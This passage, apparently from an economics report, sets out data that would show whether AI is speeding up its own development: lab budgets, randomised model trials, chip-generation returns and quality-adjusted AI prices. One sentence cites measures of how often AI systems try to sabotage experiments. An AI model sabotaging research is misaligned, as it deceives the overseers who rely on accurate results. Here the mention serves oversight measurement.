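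| Activation time | Share of research that AI completes unaided | AI labs and evaluators with access to their records | AI does most research unaided, but progress doesn't speed up | Progress speeds up as that share rises, without a matching rise in computing |
| Return on AI capital | Income, useful life and reinvestment for each generation of equipment | Data centre owners | Returns fall steeply as the stock of chips grows | Returns hold up while the stock grows several-fold |
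| AI share | Value added by AI, with prices adjusted for quality | Cloud companies, AI labs and statistical agencies | AI gets much cheaper and its income falls relative to wages | AI gets much cheaper and its income rises relative to wages |

No single result in the table would be decisive. For instance, high returns might come from a shortage of chips, and a company could automate its research for years before this affected other industries.

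### Inside the labs

Cunningham and colleagues listed the data they would need to improve their estimate of AI's feedback on its own development. They most want to know how fast algorithms are improving inside the labs, how research budgets divide between inputs, and how much of the research AI contributes. They found no data on spending for *inference*, the computation that runs AI models for researchers.

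The share of research spending that goes to inference matters because total research effort grows at the average rate of its inputs, weighted by spending. Suppose the number of researchers and the computing used for experiments both triple in a year, while inference for research grows a hundredfold. If inference takes 1 percent of the budget, total effort grows about 3.1-fold. If it takes 10 percent, effort grows about 4.3-fold. If algorithmic efficiency triples in both cases, each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index must raise research productivity by 16 percent in the first case and 20 percent in the second for acceleration to occur. Inference's share of the budget, which a lab's accounts would show, could therefore change the threshold by a quarter.

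Labs could instead report their total research spending, adjusted for the prices of what they buy. No existing price index is suitable, because computing gets cheaper quickly and wages don't. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that each lab build its own index. They also ask for data on how much computation was used to train models released after 2024, and for tests of the same algorithms in small and large training runs, which would show how much of the measured progress depends on scale.

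The effect of better AI on research productivity is the hardest part to measure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7 on the index, so acceleration would be self-sustaining only if switching to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive. A lab could test this by randomly assigning researchers to one of the two models and comparing what each group achieves.

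Such a trial would need about 870 people using each model to have an 80 percent chance of telling the required 15 percent gain from the 9 percent that the calibration found. This assumes that researchers' measured output has a standard deviation of 0.5 in logarithms, so that someone one standard deviation above the average produces about 1.6 times as much as the average researcher. With models four points apart, 55 people in each group would be enough, because the difference between the two predictions is four times as large. The trial would still measure individual researchers' output, which is only part of total research effort.

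Labs could also randomly vary how much staff and computing teams get, to measure how well one makes up for a shortage of the other. This would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues propose a cheaper version that uses AI agents in place of extra staff. It would be cheaper still for a lab to ask its managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. If the managers expected little from more researchers alone but a lot from both, that would support the view that experiments limit the pace of research. Managers' guesses are weak evidence, though they may be better than the 27 observations behind the existing estimates.

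For the activation time, the most useful figure would be the share of research projects that AI completes without help, from choosing a question to interpreting the results. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose fourteen measures of automation and its effects. About half mainly concern how well people can oversee AI research, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage experiments. Several others bear on growth:

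- comparing AI working alone with people working alone and with mixed teams on the same research tasks
- recording how researchers divide their time, with software that classifies what is on their screens
- counting researchers by team and seniority
- tracking how computing is divided between training, experiments and running AI researchers
- calculating computing's share of all research spending
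- listing what AI may do without a person's approval.

Comparing mixed teams of people and AI with AI alone would be the most informative test of when AI can take over research. As long as the mixed teams do better, people are contributing something. If adding people made no difference across a wide range of real projects, research would be close to automatable. These trials are expensive because they need skilled researchers, and the results depend heavily on which tasks the organisers choose.

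Research headcount is easier to collect but harder to interpret, because automation could lower or raise it. AI might reduce the number of researchers a lab needs, but until it can do all of the research, it can also make each remaining researcher more valuable, so a lab close to full automation might still be hiring. Computing's share of research spending has the same weakness as capital's share of national income, because larger experiments raise it even if AI does none of the work.

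Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend that labs collect most of the data. Outsiders could estimate headcount and computing use from public sources, and governments could gather sensitive figures in confidence and publish totals for the whole industry.

The labs have since started to report some of these measures. Besides Anthropic's figures on AI-led research, OpenAI now reports how fast it runs experiments and how often people have to intervene in AI's work on tasks of different lengths, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). The intervention figures come closest to measuring unaided work. If people rarely had to step in even on tasks that would take a person several weeks, it would be hard to argue that activation was still many years away. Neither company has said what level of any measure would lead it to limit automation.

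### Inside the data centres

Measuring the return on AI capital would require owners of data centres to report income separately for each generation of chips. An average over all their equipment can overstate the return while the stock is growing. Suppose every $100 of chips earns $45 in its first year, $30 in its second and $15 in its third, after which the chips are worthless. The owner loses $10 on every $100 spent. But if spending doubles every year, more than half of the chips are always in their first year, and the whole stock earns 36 percent a year on its original cost. After deducting a third of that cost each year for depreciation, the owner reports a net return of 3 percent.

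Data broken down by chip generation would reveal the loss of value within three years. They would also show how long chips remain worth running, which would settle much of the disagreement about depreciation. Market rents for older chips are a partial substitute, since a four-year-old chip that still rents for a good price hasn't lost all its value.

Reinvestment also needs separate reporting, because total spending doesn't show how much of it came from older chips' earnings. If income from AI covered most new investment, and owners kept reinvesting a steady share of that income as their chips became more productive, that would support the faster-than-exponential version of the two-part model. If most of the money still came from other businesses and borrowing, it would be too early to apply that model.

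### Pricing what AI produces

The AI share by value uses the prices customers pay, so it needs no adjustment for quality. But a small share could mean that AI produces little, or that it produces an enormous amount that sells at very low prices. To tell these apart, statisticians also need a price for AI services of constant quality.

Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, propose tracking this price together with the income that goes to AI capital. They use the *rental price* of AI capital, meaning the cost of using one unit of it for a year. If firms choose the cheapest combination of AI and labour, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between them:

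ln(AI income / labour income) = constant + (σ − 1) × ln(wage / rental price)

If AI's rental price halves relative to wages, AI's income relative to labour's rises by 41 percent when σ is 1.5 and falls by 29 percent when σ is 0.5. A few years of large price changes could therefore test the main assumption behind the slow-growth case. The test is imperfect because AI's income also rises when AI spreads to new tasks. Firms may also need years to reorganise before they can make full use of cheaper AI, so early data would understate the eventual response.

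The price is difficult to measure. Suppose a subscription to an AI service stays at $20 a month while the service becomes 50 percent better and other prices rise by 3 percent. The subscription's quality-adjusted price has fallen by 35 percent relative to other goods, but an index that ignored quality would show a fall of only 3 percent. No official price index captures this kind of improvement in AI. It is also unclear what "50 percent better" means for a model that can do a job its predecessor couldn't.

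If the quality of AI output improved at a steady rate, an index that ignored quality would understate growth, but the measured growth rate would still be constant, so the test of exponential growth would be little affected. If the improvement sped up, however, the index would not show the acceleration that the test is meant to find.

Cloud computing also makes it hard to measure how much AI capital each industry uses. A hospital that buys servers records an investment, but one that rents them through the cloud usually records an operating expense. The income from the rented servers then appears in the software industry's accounts, and the hospital seems to use hardly any AI capital. Cloud companies could help by reporting their sales by customer industry. A few companies also make most of the world's investment in leading AI models, so national averages may describe those companies better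 than the rest of the economy.

GDP leaves out AI's *consumer surplus*, the amount people would pay for AI beyond what they do pay. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts this surplus at $172 billion a year in the United States by early 2026, equivalent to about half a percent of GDP. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab estimates it by asking people how much money they would accept to give up generative AI. The amount per user rose between July 2025 and March 2026, then fell slightly by July. Including the surplus would make AI's contribution look considerably larger, but would change its growth rate only if the surplus grew at a different rate from the AI output that GDP already counts.

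Bontadini and colleagues have built a trial price index for AI services. The index has fallen rapidly, which on its own would suggest that AI will spread widely in the coming years. But their estimates of how firms respond to changing prices are more consistent with weak links and with too little investment so far in reorganising firms around AI.
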